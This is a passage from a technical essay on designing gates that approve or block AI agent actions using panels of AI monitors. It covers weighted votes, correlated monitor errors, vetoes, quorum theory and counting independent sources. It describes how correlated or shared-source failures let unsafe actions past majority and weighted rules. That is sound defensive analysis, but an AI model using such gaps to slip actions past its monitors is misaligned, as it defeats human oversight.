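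An operator who expects serious mistakes will usually be in the lower half of the table. There the strong monitor has a veto but cannot approve alone, and under unanimity every monitor has a veto. At least in this example, limiting influence conflicts less with accuracy at a strict gate than at a balanced one.

### Accuracies that have to be estimated

In practice the designer has to estimate the error rates from test cases. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that no rule for turning test results into decisions is best for every possible set of true accuracies. The obvious method is to put each monitor's measured accuracy into the log-odds formula. A monitor that made no mistakes in testing then gets an infinite weight and overrules all the others, even if the test had only ten cases.

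For small samples, one cautious alternative is to use the measured accuracy minus one half as the weight. This weight never exceeds one half, so it can't become infinite, but it also can't take full advantage of one very good monitor. A Bayesian designer starts with a prior belief about each monitor's accuracy and updates it using the monitor's results. If the prior treats all accuracies as equally likely, a monitor with 50 correct answers out of 50 gets a weight of log 51, or 3.93.

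In the three-monitor example, 100 test cases would leave a standard error of about 3.6 points around an accuracy of 84.5%, so the designer couldn't tell whether the first monitor should have a third of the influence or all of it. The wrong choice makes the panel only slightly less accurate when the monitor's true accuracy is close to 84.5%, so the designer can choose on security grounds.

Berend and Kontorovich also show that, when the accuracies are known, the error of the best weighted vote is at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p_i − 1/2) · w_i. The bound is useful only for large panels. For accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, it is 69%, while the true error is 17.4%.

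### Why correlated errors break the derivation

The argument for log-odds weights multiplies the probabilities of the separate votes, which is valid only if the votes are independent. If two monitors run on the same model and always agree, the second approval adds no evidence, but the formula still counts it in full.

When the monitors' errors are not independent, the gate should still approve an action if the vote pattern is at least κ times as likely for a good action as for a bad one. But the monitors' separate error rates no longer determine the probability of each of the 2^n patterns, and sometimes no weighted vote approves exactly the patterns that pass this test.

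Shapley and Grofman construct such a case with nine voters in three groups of three. In each group, one voter is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90% of the time, so any given voter has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of all nine is right in 88.6% of cases. Taking a majority within each group and then a majority of the groups is right in 90.5%, and they show that no weighted rule does as well. The nine-voter majority and the two-stage majority both give each voter a ninth of the influence, so comparing influence would show no difference between them.

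In this example, at least one member of each group of three is always wrong, so a unanimous vote must be wrong. The best rule for a single group therefore follows a 2–1 majority but reverses a unanimous vote, which raises its accuracy from 81% to 82%. No approval rule can do this, because an extra approval would change the result from yes to no.

These voters' errors are negatively correlated, because when one voter is right, the others are more likely to be wrong. AI monitors instead tend to err together, but unanimity can still be suspicious. In Li and Hai's model, each monitor has a hidden score for an action and approves the action when the score is below a cutoff. Part of the score is the monitor's own, and part is shared with the rest of the panel. The latent correlation ρ is the fraction of the score's variance that comes from the shared part, and it may differ between good and bad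 actions.

If ρ is the same for good and bad actions and the monitors are equally accurate, more approvals are always stronger evidence that an action is good, and a threshold remains the best rule. If the monitors' errors are more correlated on bad actions, a unanimous approval may mean that they have all made the same mistake. Li and Hai give an example of a panel of nine, with approval rates of 75% for good actions and 25% for bad ones, in which nine approvals are weaker evidence of a good action than eight. A gate that used this fact would have to wait for every vote, because a late approval could still stop the action.

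### A test of pair terms

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the dependence with an Ising model. The probability of a vote pattern depends on each judge's own tendency and on a coupling for every pair of judges, which makes joint approval more or less likely. If the couplings are the same for both kinds of case, they cancel when one compares the pattern's probabilities for the two kinds. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, though fitting it properly requires a model of the correlation. If the couplings differ, the best rule also adds or subtracts an amount for each pair that approves together, which is the form of the pair-or-pair rule.

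They tested the idea with six AI judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. All the methods except the equal-weight vote estimated their parameters from votes alone, without the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

| Task | Equal weights | Weights assuming independence | Weights allowing for correlation | Weights and pair terms |
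|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 61 or less | 61 | 64 | 68 |

For summaries, equal weights scored 60. Most of the gain on the first two tasks comes from better weights. Only the last column uses a rule that isn't a weighted vote, and it adds two to four points. This is evidence for rules without weights, but the comparison isn't fair to the best weighted rule, because a designer with labelled cases could fit the weights directly. The richer rule also needs 22 numbers instead of 7, because six judges form 15 pairs.

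The theory allows for much larger differences. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, for some panels in which every judge is better than chance, a vote that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges join, while the best rule's error vanishes. In their construction, the judges agree more strongly with one another on one kind of case than on the other, and sometimes they all agree on the wrong answer. The best rule uses only how strongly they agree, not which answer they agree on. An operator is unlikely to accept a gate that works like this.

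### How strongly AI monitors' errors are correlated

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on 1,557 cases in four screening tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematical problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model voted on each case four times, once with its most likely answer and three times with some randomness.

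Asking the same model three times and taking the majority vote reduced the average loss by only 0.001, and the median latent correlation between repeated votes was 1.00. Votes from open-weight models of different families were less correlated, but their latent correlation still averaged about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because the correlation can't be estimated for them.

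The next table applies a latent correlation of 0.6 to the familiar panel of five, in which each monitor approves 80% of good actions and 25% of bad ones:

| Approvals needed | Unsafe approvals, independent | Unsafe approvals, correlated | False blocks, independent | False blocks, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 52.5% | 0.03% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 21.2% | 5.8% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 67.2% | 45.0% |

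Unanimity lets through about 55 times as many bad actions as it would if the monitors erred independently. It also blocks fewer good ones, because the monitors tend to be right on the same cases. Majority voting lets through more bad actions and blocks more good ones than it would with independent errors, and its unsafe approval rate of 21.2% is barely lower than a single monitor's. Adding monitors doesn't solve this. In the same model, the majority vote of an unlimited number of monitors, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong in 14% of cases.

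Li and Hai then asked how much a designer gains by knowing the correlations. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the cases and used them to choose a threshold for each panel. On the other half they measured the loss, again weighting unsafe approvals by κ. Averaged over panels and over values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and multiplied by 100, the loss was:

- 60.25 for a majority vote
- 52.50 for the threshold that would be best if errors were independent
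- 50.77 for the threshold chosen with the correlations.

About four fifths of the improvement came from taking costs into account. Modelling the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but added only 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), a modest gain for the amount of estimation involved. The panels' makeup mattered more. Mixed panels gained about 20% over majority voting, while repeated votes from one model gained only 2%.

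Buying models from different companies does not guarantee independence. After allowing for differences in capability, Li and Hai found no clear difference in correlation between models of the same family and models of different families.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it says how many independent answers would give an average as precise as k correlated ones:

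effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. (This is an ordinary correlation between errors. Li and Hai's latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.41 on that scale for monitors that approve half the time, so the two studies roughly agree.)

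The panel was right on 72.0% of cases, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli tried to close the gap between the panel and an equivalent panel of independent judges by changing the weights. The best method that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Li and Hai's open-weight models had lower correlation estimates on all four tasks when they reasoned, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the models and the task.

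Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. But on the 179 cases where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. More importantly, the conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third vote does not follow from the formula. The formula describes the precision of an equal-weight average and does not limit how much information a rule could gain by using the pattern of agreement.

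A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, checked labels for products in an online shop. Their average error correlation was 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes. Still, no single judge did better than their majority, which agreed with the final labels in 95.0% of cases. That figure somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy, because the panel itself had confirmed most of the final labels. An expert who audited 100 unanimous decisions overturned none, though 100 cases can't rule out an error rate of 2% or 3%. Three models with one prompt each also beat one model with three prompts, by 91.8% to 89.9% on average.

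Li and Hai compared thresholds with equal weights, and Kohli compared ways of weighting the judges. Their results show that reweighting a correlated panel has limited value. They don't show how much a different kind of rule would gain, because neither study tested rules without weights in general.

### A theorem in favour of weighted majorities

Another argument for weights doesn't require the votes to be independent. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) considers rules that treat approval and rejection alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the decision. It examines which of these rules can be trusted when the votes may depend on each other in any way.

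Their condition concerns each voter's effect, which is the probability that the panel is right when this voter is right, minus the probability that the panel is right when this voter is wrong. If every voter is right with probability p, which is above 1/2, and no effect is larger than δ, a weighted majority is right with probability at least

1 − δ · p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2).

With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is 94.7%. The proof uses the fact that, on average, voters with a share p of the weight are right, but when the panel is wrong, voters with at most half of the weight are right. Wrong decisions therefore coincide with unusually many wrong votes, so the effects can be small only if wrong decisions are rare.

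They also prove a converse. For any other rule that treats approval and rejection alike, there is some dependence under which every voter is right more than half the time and the panel is always wrong. In the example of nine voters in three groups, suppose all three members of one randomly chosen group are right, along with one randomly chosen member of each other group. Each voter is right with probability 5/9, but two of the three groups have a wrong majority, so the panel is always wrong. A simple majority of the nine would always be right. Under the dependence that Shapley and Grofman chose, the same group rule beats every weighted one.

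A designer who knows nothing about the dependence thus has a reason to prefer weights if the effects are small. This condition concerns effects, which differ from influence. If all monitors always vote alike, none of them can change a majority decision by itself, yet each has an effect of 1, since the panel is right exactly when that monitor is.

Correlated AI monitors are closer to this extreme than to independence. With a latent correlation of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8, each monitor's effect on a majority vote is about 0.44 however large the panel is. The theorem then guarantees an accuracy of only 77%, below the 80% of a single monitor, although the majority vote's actual accuracy in the model is 86%. With no limit on the effects, the guarantee falls to 60%.

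The theorem's guarantee also covers some rules that no weights and quota can express, such as the invoice rule. Häggström and colleagues count a rule as a weighted majority even if it breaks ties arbitrarily, and their proof of the guarantee doesn't require the rule to treat approval and rejection alike. The invoice rule approves whenever three of the four monitors approve, rejects whenever three reject, and approves some two-two splits but not others. It therefore has the same guarantee as an equal-weight vote.

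## Shared failures and requirements that weights cannot express

Weights can easily express the common requirement that no action may run without one particular monitor's approval. A monitor has a veto exactly when the total weight of the others is below the quota, so a designer can create a veto by adding the same, large enough amount to that monitor's weight and to the quota. Nothing changes for sets that include this monitor, because their weight and the quota rise equally. Sets without it keep their old weight and can't reach the new quota, even when all the other monitors approve.

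For example, adding 2 to monitor 1's weight and to the quota turns the majority vote [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] into [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], which approves when monitor 1 and at least two others do.

The designer can repeat this step for other monitors, or add a new monitor with a weight of zero and give it a veto. The designer can just as easily let one monitor approve alone by setting its weight equal to the quota. But if weights can't express a rule, adding a veto doesn't change that. Suppose a company requires a human's approval on top of the invoice rule. Weights can't express the combined rule either, because any that did would also work for the invoice rule after subtracting the human's weight from the quota.

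### When a weighted sum overrides a veto

Some gates add up scores instead of votes. Besanson considers checks that each return a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a veto, meaning that the action must not run. The gate approves the action if the weighted sum of the scores reaches a threshold τ. Let L* be the total weight minus the smallest weight. He shows in a lemma that the gate can override at least one check's veto exactly when τ is at most L*.

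Suppose the lightest check returns 0 and all the others return 1. The sum is then L*, so the action runs if τ is at most L*. If any check returns 0, the sum is at most the total weight minus that check's weight, which is never more than L*. A threshold above L* therefore lets any single check block the action.

An earlier draft of the paper made the stronger claim that any score that rises with each check's score and lets some action through can override a veto. A reviewer refuted it with three checks of weight 1 and a threshold of 2.5. Any two checks can reach only 2, so each of the three has a veto.

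With positive weights and yes-or-no votes, a threshold above L* requires every check to approve. Graded scores add a further problem. Three scores of 0.8 total only 2.4, so a gate with a threshold of 2.5 stops the action even though no check objects to it.

Besanson argues that hard requirements should be treated as constraints rather than added into a sum. His checks cover permission, budget and evidence, and the most restrictive response decides, so strong evidence does not make up for missing permission. Weighted scores can still help to choose among actions that satisfy every constraint. He does not present this approach as new. XACML, a standard language for access-control policies, has long had a "deny-overrides" option that works the same way.

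He also tested every combination of responses from three checks with five possible responses each. Of the 125 combinations, 98 contain at least one response that should stop the action. Across 264 choices of weights and threshold, the worst let through 48 of those 98. This result is less alarming because that choice gives one check all the weight and ignores the other two.

In the same test, one of the five responses, escalation to a human, scored 0.25 instead of 0, even though it also stops the action. That was sometimes enough to lift the sum over a threshold that an outright block would have kept it under. A designer who adds scores should give zero to every response meant to stop the action.

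### Two pairs that fail together

In a larger panel, giving every monitor a veto blocks too many good actions. A designer may instead require at least one approval from each of several groups, as the invoice rule does. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 read the invoice, and monitors 3 and 4 read the vendor record. On a bad action, the two monitors reading the same document both approve 5% of the time and both reject otherwise. Errors on one document are independent of errors on the other. On a good action, each monitor wrongly rejects 10% of the time, independently of the others.

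| Rule | Unsafe approvals | False blocks | Banzhaf index of monitors 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1; 1, 1, 1, 1] | 9.75% | 0.01% | 25% each |
| [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] | 9.75% | 0.37% | 25% each |
| [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] | 0.25% | 5.23% | 25% each |
| [4; 1, 1, 1, 1] | 0.25% | 34.39% | 25% each |
| One from each pair | 0.25% | 1.99% | 25% each |
| [5; 3, 1, 2, 2] | 0.25% | 3.61% | 41.7%, 8.3%, 25%, 25% |

With a quota of 2, one bad document is enough for an unsafe approval, which happens in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of cases. With a quota of 3, both documents must be bad, which happens in 0.05² = 0.25% of cases, but the panel blocks a good action whenever two monitors wrongly reject it. Requiring one approval from each pair is just as safe and blocks a good action only if both readers of the same document reject, which happens in 1 − (1 − 0.1²)² = 1.99% of cases.

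Equal weights therefore give exactly the same influence distribution as this rule, but they either let through 39 times as many bad actions or block more than twice as many good ones.

Unequal weights do somewhat better. To keep unsafe approvals at 0.25%, a weighted rule has to reject {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The trading test then implies that it can't approve both {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or both {1, 4} and {2, 3}. It therefore has to reject at least one set from each of these two pairs of sets, and each rejection adds 0.81 points of false blocks. The minimum false-block rate is 1.99% + 1.62% = 3.61%, which [5; 3, 1, 2, 2] achieves by rejecting {2, 3} and {2, 4}. This is the best weighted substitute by error rates, but its influence distribution has a total deviation of 0.333 from the original, so a designer looking for the closest influence distribution wouldn't choose it.

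As before, κ is the odds that an action is bad multiplied by the relative harm of an unsafe approval. For κ between about 0.21 and 392, no approval rule of any kind has a lower expected loss here than the "one from each pair" rule.

The example leaves out chance errors on bad actions. If each monitor also independently approves a bad action 1% of the time when its document is sound, unsafe approvals rise to 0.47% for the rule requiring one approval from each pair, 0.46% for [5; 3, 1, 2, 2] and 0.44% for the rule requiring any three approvals. False blocks stay the same, so the comparison hardly changes. It does change if the two readers of a document err independently. Every set of two monitors then provides equally strong evidence, and requiring one approval from each pair is never better than both equal-weight rules with quotas of 2 and 3.

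### A grid of nine monitors

In the two-pair example, weights cost some accuracy. For some patterns of failure, they can't give a guarantee that another rule gives. Zanolini describes such a case, with three models that each read three sources:

| | Invoice | Vendor record | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model C | 7 | 8 | 9 |

On any action, one model and one source may fail together, and all five of the nine monitors in that row or column may then vote wrongly. For example, if model A and the invoice fail, monitors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 may be wrong, and only 5, 6, 8 and 9 are certain to be right. A rule is safe if it never approves a bad action under any such failure, and live if it never blocks a good action under any such failure.

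No weighted rule is both. Let the weights add up to W and the quota be q.

1. There are nine possible failures, one for each choice of a row and a column. Each monitor belongs to five of them: three that include its row and three that include its column, with one counted twice.
2. The average weight of the five failing monitors, over all nine failures, is therefore 5W/9. The average weight of the four remaining monitors is 4W/9.
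3. A safe rule must reject when only the five failing monitors approve. Each group of five then weighs less than q, so 5W/9 is less than q.
4. A live rule must approve when only the other four approve. Each group of four then weighs at least q, so 4W/9 is at least q.

Together these would make 5W/9 smaller than 4W/9, which is impossible. The proof covers every choice of weights, however unequal.

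A simple rule without weights, which takes a majority vote within each row and then follows the majority of the three rows, is both safe and live. If model A and the invoice fail, all of row A may be wrong, but rows B and C each contain only one failing monitor, which the other two outvote. So two of the three rows are right, whether the action is good or bad. The same argument works for any other row and column.

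This is the group rule from Shapley and Grofman's example with nine voters. It has the same influence distribution as the majority vote [5; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], so the loss of influence is zero. Both rules also approve half of the 512 possible sets, so neither is stricter. But the majority vote approves a bad action whenever the five failing monitors all approve it.

A designer can't foresee this from Kurz's worst-case results, because no safe and live rule for the grid is complete. Any such rule approves {1, 2, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 8, 9}. Trading monitor 4 for monitor 8 gives {1, 2, 5, 8} and {4, 5, 6, 9}. Every monitor in the first new set is in row A or the vendor-record column, and every monitor in the second is in row B or the portal column, so the rule must reject both. A complete rule ranks the monitors, and no ranking is possible when a one-for-one trade leaves both sets insufficient.

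Four wrong monitors can defeat the group rule if they form a majority in two rows, as 1, 2, 4 and 5 do, while a plain majority withstands any four failures. The group rule's advantage depends on the failures following rows and columns. If all nine monitors erred independently and each was right 80% of the time, the plain majority would be right in 98.0% of cases and the group rule in 97.0%.

A designer who insists on weights can add monitors. With three models and five sources, one model and one source together account for seven of the fifteen monitors, so eight remain if both fail. Equal weights with a quota of 8 are then safe and live. A four-by-four grid also works, since seven of sixteen can fail and nine remain. For this pattern of failure, using weights requires at least six extra monitors.

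The grid is a simplification, and Zanolini found no real panel that failed in exactly this way. In his measurements, monitors that wrongly approved the same payment shared a source, and sharing a model had no additional effect.

### A criterion for when counting is enough

Zanolini gives a general test that treats the two kinds of error separately. One list contains the sets of monitors that may all approve the same bad action, and a second contains the sets that may all reject the same good one. To be safe, a rule has to reject an action if the only monitors approving it are those in a set on the first list. To be live, it has to be able to approve an action even when every monitor in a set on the second list rejects it.

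An approval rule that does both exists exactly when no set from the first list and set from the second together contain the whole panel. Suppose two such sets did. If the second set wrongly rejected a good action, every approval would come from monitors in the first set. The gate could receive the same votes on a bad action if those monitors wrongly approved it, so no rule could decide both cases correctly.

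Weights need a stronger condition. Let the weights add up to 1, and let a be the weight of the heaviest set on the first list and r that of the heaviest set on the second. Safety requires a quota above a. Liveness requires a quota of at most 1 − r. Both are possible exactly when

a + r < 1.

A linear program can find the weights that minimize a + r. Zanolini calls this minimum ν (nu). A safe and live weighted rule exists exactly when ν is below 1. For the nine-monitor grid, both lists contain the same groups of five, and ν is 5/9 + 5/9 = 10/9.

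The two lists interact in a panel of twelve monitors, one for each pairing of four models with three sources. On a bad action, all four readers of any one source may wrongly approve, so their approvals must not be enough to pass it. On a good action, any three models may wrongly reject, so the approvals of the three monitors that run the fourth model must be enough. No vote count can satisfy both conditions, and unequal weights don't help, because ν is 1/3 + 3/4 = 13/12, which is above 1. A rule that requires approvals from readers of at least two sources is both safe and live, because the three remaining monitors each read a different source.

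If at most two models can wrongly reject together, at least six monitors remain, and ν falls to 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. An equal-weight vote with a quota of 5 or 6 is enough. So weights fail in the original case because wrongful rejections can spread so widely, even though wrongful approvals never spread beyond a single source.

The smallest panel with this problem has four monitors. The first list contains {1, 2} and {3, 4}, for instance because each pair shares a source, and the second contains {1, 3} and {2, 4}, for instance because each pair shares a model. Here ν is exactly 1. If rules that differ only in how the monitors are numbered count as one, three rules are safe and live, and these are the only three four-monitor rules that weights cannot express.

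When several rules qualify, the designer can choose according to which list is more reliable. The most permissive safe rule approves unless some set on the first list contains all the approvers. For the four monitors above, this rule requires approval from at least one monitor in each pair. It depends only on the first list, so it stays safe even if the designer has badly underestimated which monitors may wrongly reject. The strictest live rule depends only on the second list, so it stays live even if the designer has badly underestimated which monitors may wrongly approve.

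### Votes and lists of groups in distributed systems

Computer scientists met the same choice when they began to keep copies of a database on several machines. A network failure can split the machines into groups that can't communicate, and at most one group may keep changing the data. One solution is to give each machine a number of votes and let a group act if it has a majority of all the votes. Another is to list the groups that may act, making sure that any two of them share a machine.

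*How to assign votes in a distributed system* (Garcia-Molina and Barbara, 1985) showed that lists of overlapping groups are more general than votes. The comparison mainly concerns lists that can't be improved, meaning that no other list of overlapping groups lets all the same sets of machines act plus at least one more set. Votes can express every such list for up to five machines, but only some of them for six or more.

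One list for six machines lets any four act, and also these ten groups of three:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 6}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 3, 6}, {2, 4, 5}, {2, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 6}.

Six machines can form twenty groups of three. The list of groups that may act contains exactly one group from each complementary pair, so any two listed groups share at least one machine. Each machine belongs to five of the ten listed groups and five of the ten unlisted ones. The listed groups therefore have the same total weight as the unlisted groups however votes are assigned, so no quota can be met by every listed group and missed by every unlisted one. Each machine has a sixth of the influence, as it would if any four machines had to agree.

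The limit of five does not carry over to AI panels, where some rules that weights cannot express need only four monitors. The invoice rule lets either {1, 3} or {2, 4} act, and these sets share no member. Letting two separate halves of a database act this way would be dangerous, but it is harmless for a gate that receives all the votes in one place and decides once.

Later work explains why votes are nevertheless a good choice for many computer systems. In *Optimal availability quorum systems*, Amir and Wool (1998) looked for the list of overlapping groups most likely to include one whose machines are all working. If machines fail independently and machine i is down with probability p_i, votes always define the best list. The weights are log((1 − p_i) / p_i), the same log-odds formula that gives the most accurate panel of independent monitors, except that machines down more than half the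 time get a weight of zero. If every machine is that unreliable, the best system relies on the most reliable one alone.

When accuracies are estimated, a monitor with no recorded errors gets an infinite weight. To prevent this, Amir and Wool shift every measured failure rate slightly towards one half before applying the formula. For 14 machines observed for six months, they set the smallest possible rate to 0.0001, which limits any weight to about 13.3 with logarithms to base 2. The most reliable machine then still has a large weight, but it can't automatically overrule the rest.

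Their result doesn't conflict with the grid, because its proof multiplies the machines' separate probabilities, which is invalid when one cause can stop several machines at once.

*Read-Write Quorum Systems Made Practical* (2021) reports that operators rarely use elaborate lists, such as grids and hierarchies, and gives two reasons. The theory ignores differences between machines, uneven workloads and network delays, and it is hard to tell which design suits a given workload. The first reason matters less for a gate with a handful of monitors, which is meant to catch errors rather than serve thousands of requests quickly. The second also applies to AI panels, and is a reason to prefer requirements that an operator can state in one sentence, such as one approval from each source.

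### Counting sources instead of votes

Several proposals from 2026 count the separate causes behind approvals instead of the approvals themselves. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, list root causes, such as a data feed, a document or a tool, and record which monitors each one can affect. They also count an error by a single monitor as a separate cause. A panel's structural cut is the smallest number of causes that together can affect every member of some set of monitors whose votes are enough for approval. If three of five votes are enough and one outdated feed affects three monitors, the cut is 1.

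He and Yu prove that a panel of any size can have a cut of 1, because a single cause may reach every monitor. For a rule with a quota of m approvals, the cut is at least k exactly when no k − 1 causes together reach m monitors. Adding monitors without raising the quota therefore never increases the cut, since any set of causes that reached m monitors before still does. To strengthen a weak panel, an operator has to raise the quota or give some monitors different sources.

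The cut is only as reliable as the list of causes. One failure is enough to affect two monitors that query separate services if both services read the same database. Finding such a shared origin can lower the cut or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. He and Yu prove that the cut is a lower limit on the number of causes behind any unsafe approval if every wrong approval traces back to a listed cause and the record of which monitors each cause affects is complete. They tested the theory with simulations and published a benchmark of 120 tasks for others to run on real models, so the study does not show how often deployed panels have a low cut.

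The measure also doesn't account for false blocks. In the two-pair example, the cut is 1 for the rule that requires any two approvals, and 2 for both the rule that requires three and the rule that requires one from each pair. It identifies the unsafe rule but doesn't distinguish the other two, whose false-block rates are 5.23% and 1.99%, respectively.

On the nine-monitor grid, the designer has to specify which causes may fail together, not only how many. The plain majority and the group rule both have a cut of 2, because a row and a column together contain a majority of five monitors, and two rows contain enough to satisfy the group rule. Yet only the group rule is safe when one model and one source fail. Zanolini proves that no rule based only on the number of causes is both safe and live on this grid. To be safe, such a rule has to reject any set of approvals that two causes could explain.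 But the four monitors that are certain to be right always lie in two rows, so two failed models could also explain their approvals, and the rule would block a good action.

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single fields of an action, such as an account number or an amount. The system reads each source in isolation and, for each field, counts sources that an attacker can't corrupt together. It executes the action only if every field passes, and otherwise does nothing. A payment with a well-supported amount but a poorly supported account number is therefore blocked, whereas a single vote on the whole payment might let strong support for the amount make up for weak support for the account number.

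*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) keeps the vote but adds a diversity requirement, arguing that a simple majority is not enough when monitors fail together. It assumes that monitors with the same model family, prompt template or document collection may have strongly correlated failures, unless test data justify a lower estimate. Weights usually cannot express a rule with such a requirement. For example, if approval needs monitors from at least two families, and two of the families have two monitors each, the trade from the two-pair example applies again.

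In Zanolini's test on new payments, a rule that required approvals from readers of at least two sources wrongly stopped 0.9% of the correct payments. The best rule that counted votes was equally safe but stopped 7.4% of them. The test used one synthetic task and twelve small models, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. With two of the strongest models as monitors, weighted votes did as well as the two-source rule. For the twelve small models alone, no rule was both safe and live against every joint failure he measured, but adding a hand-written rule engine that compared the payment with the vendor record made such a rule possible.

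A gate that counts sources can still use weights. A source can count as approving when at least one of its readers approves, and the gate can then take an ordinary weighted vote among the sources. The operator still sets a few weights and a quota, but for the sources rather than the individual readers.

If each source has only one reader, the two ways of counting are the same. With the error rates of the two-pair example and a quota of 2, three monitors that each read a different source let through 0.73% of bad actions and block 2.8% of good ones. The best weighted rule for the two pairs lets through 0.25% and blocks 3.61%, but it needs four monitors. When a third independent source exists, a designer can therefore avoid much of the problem by adding a reader for that source instead of a second reader for a source that already has one.
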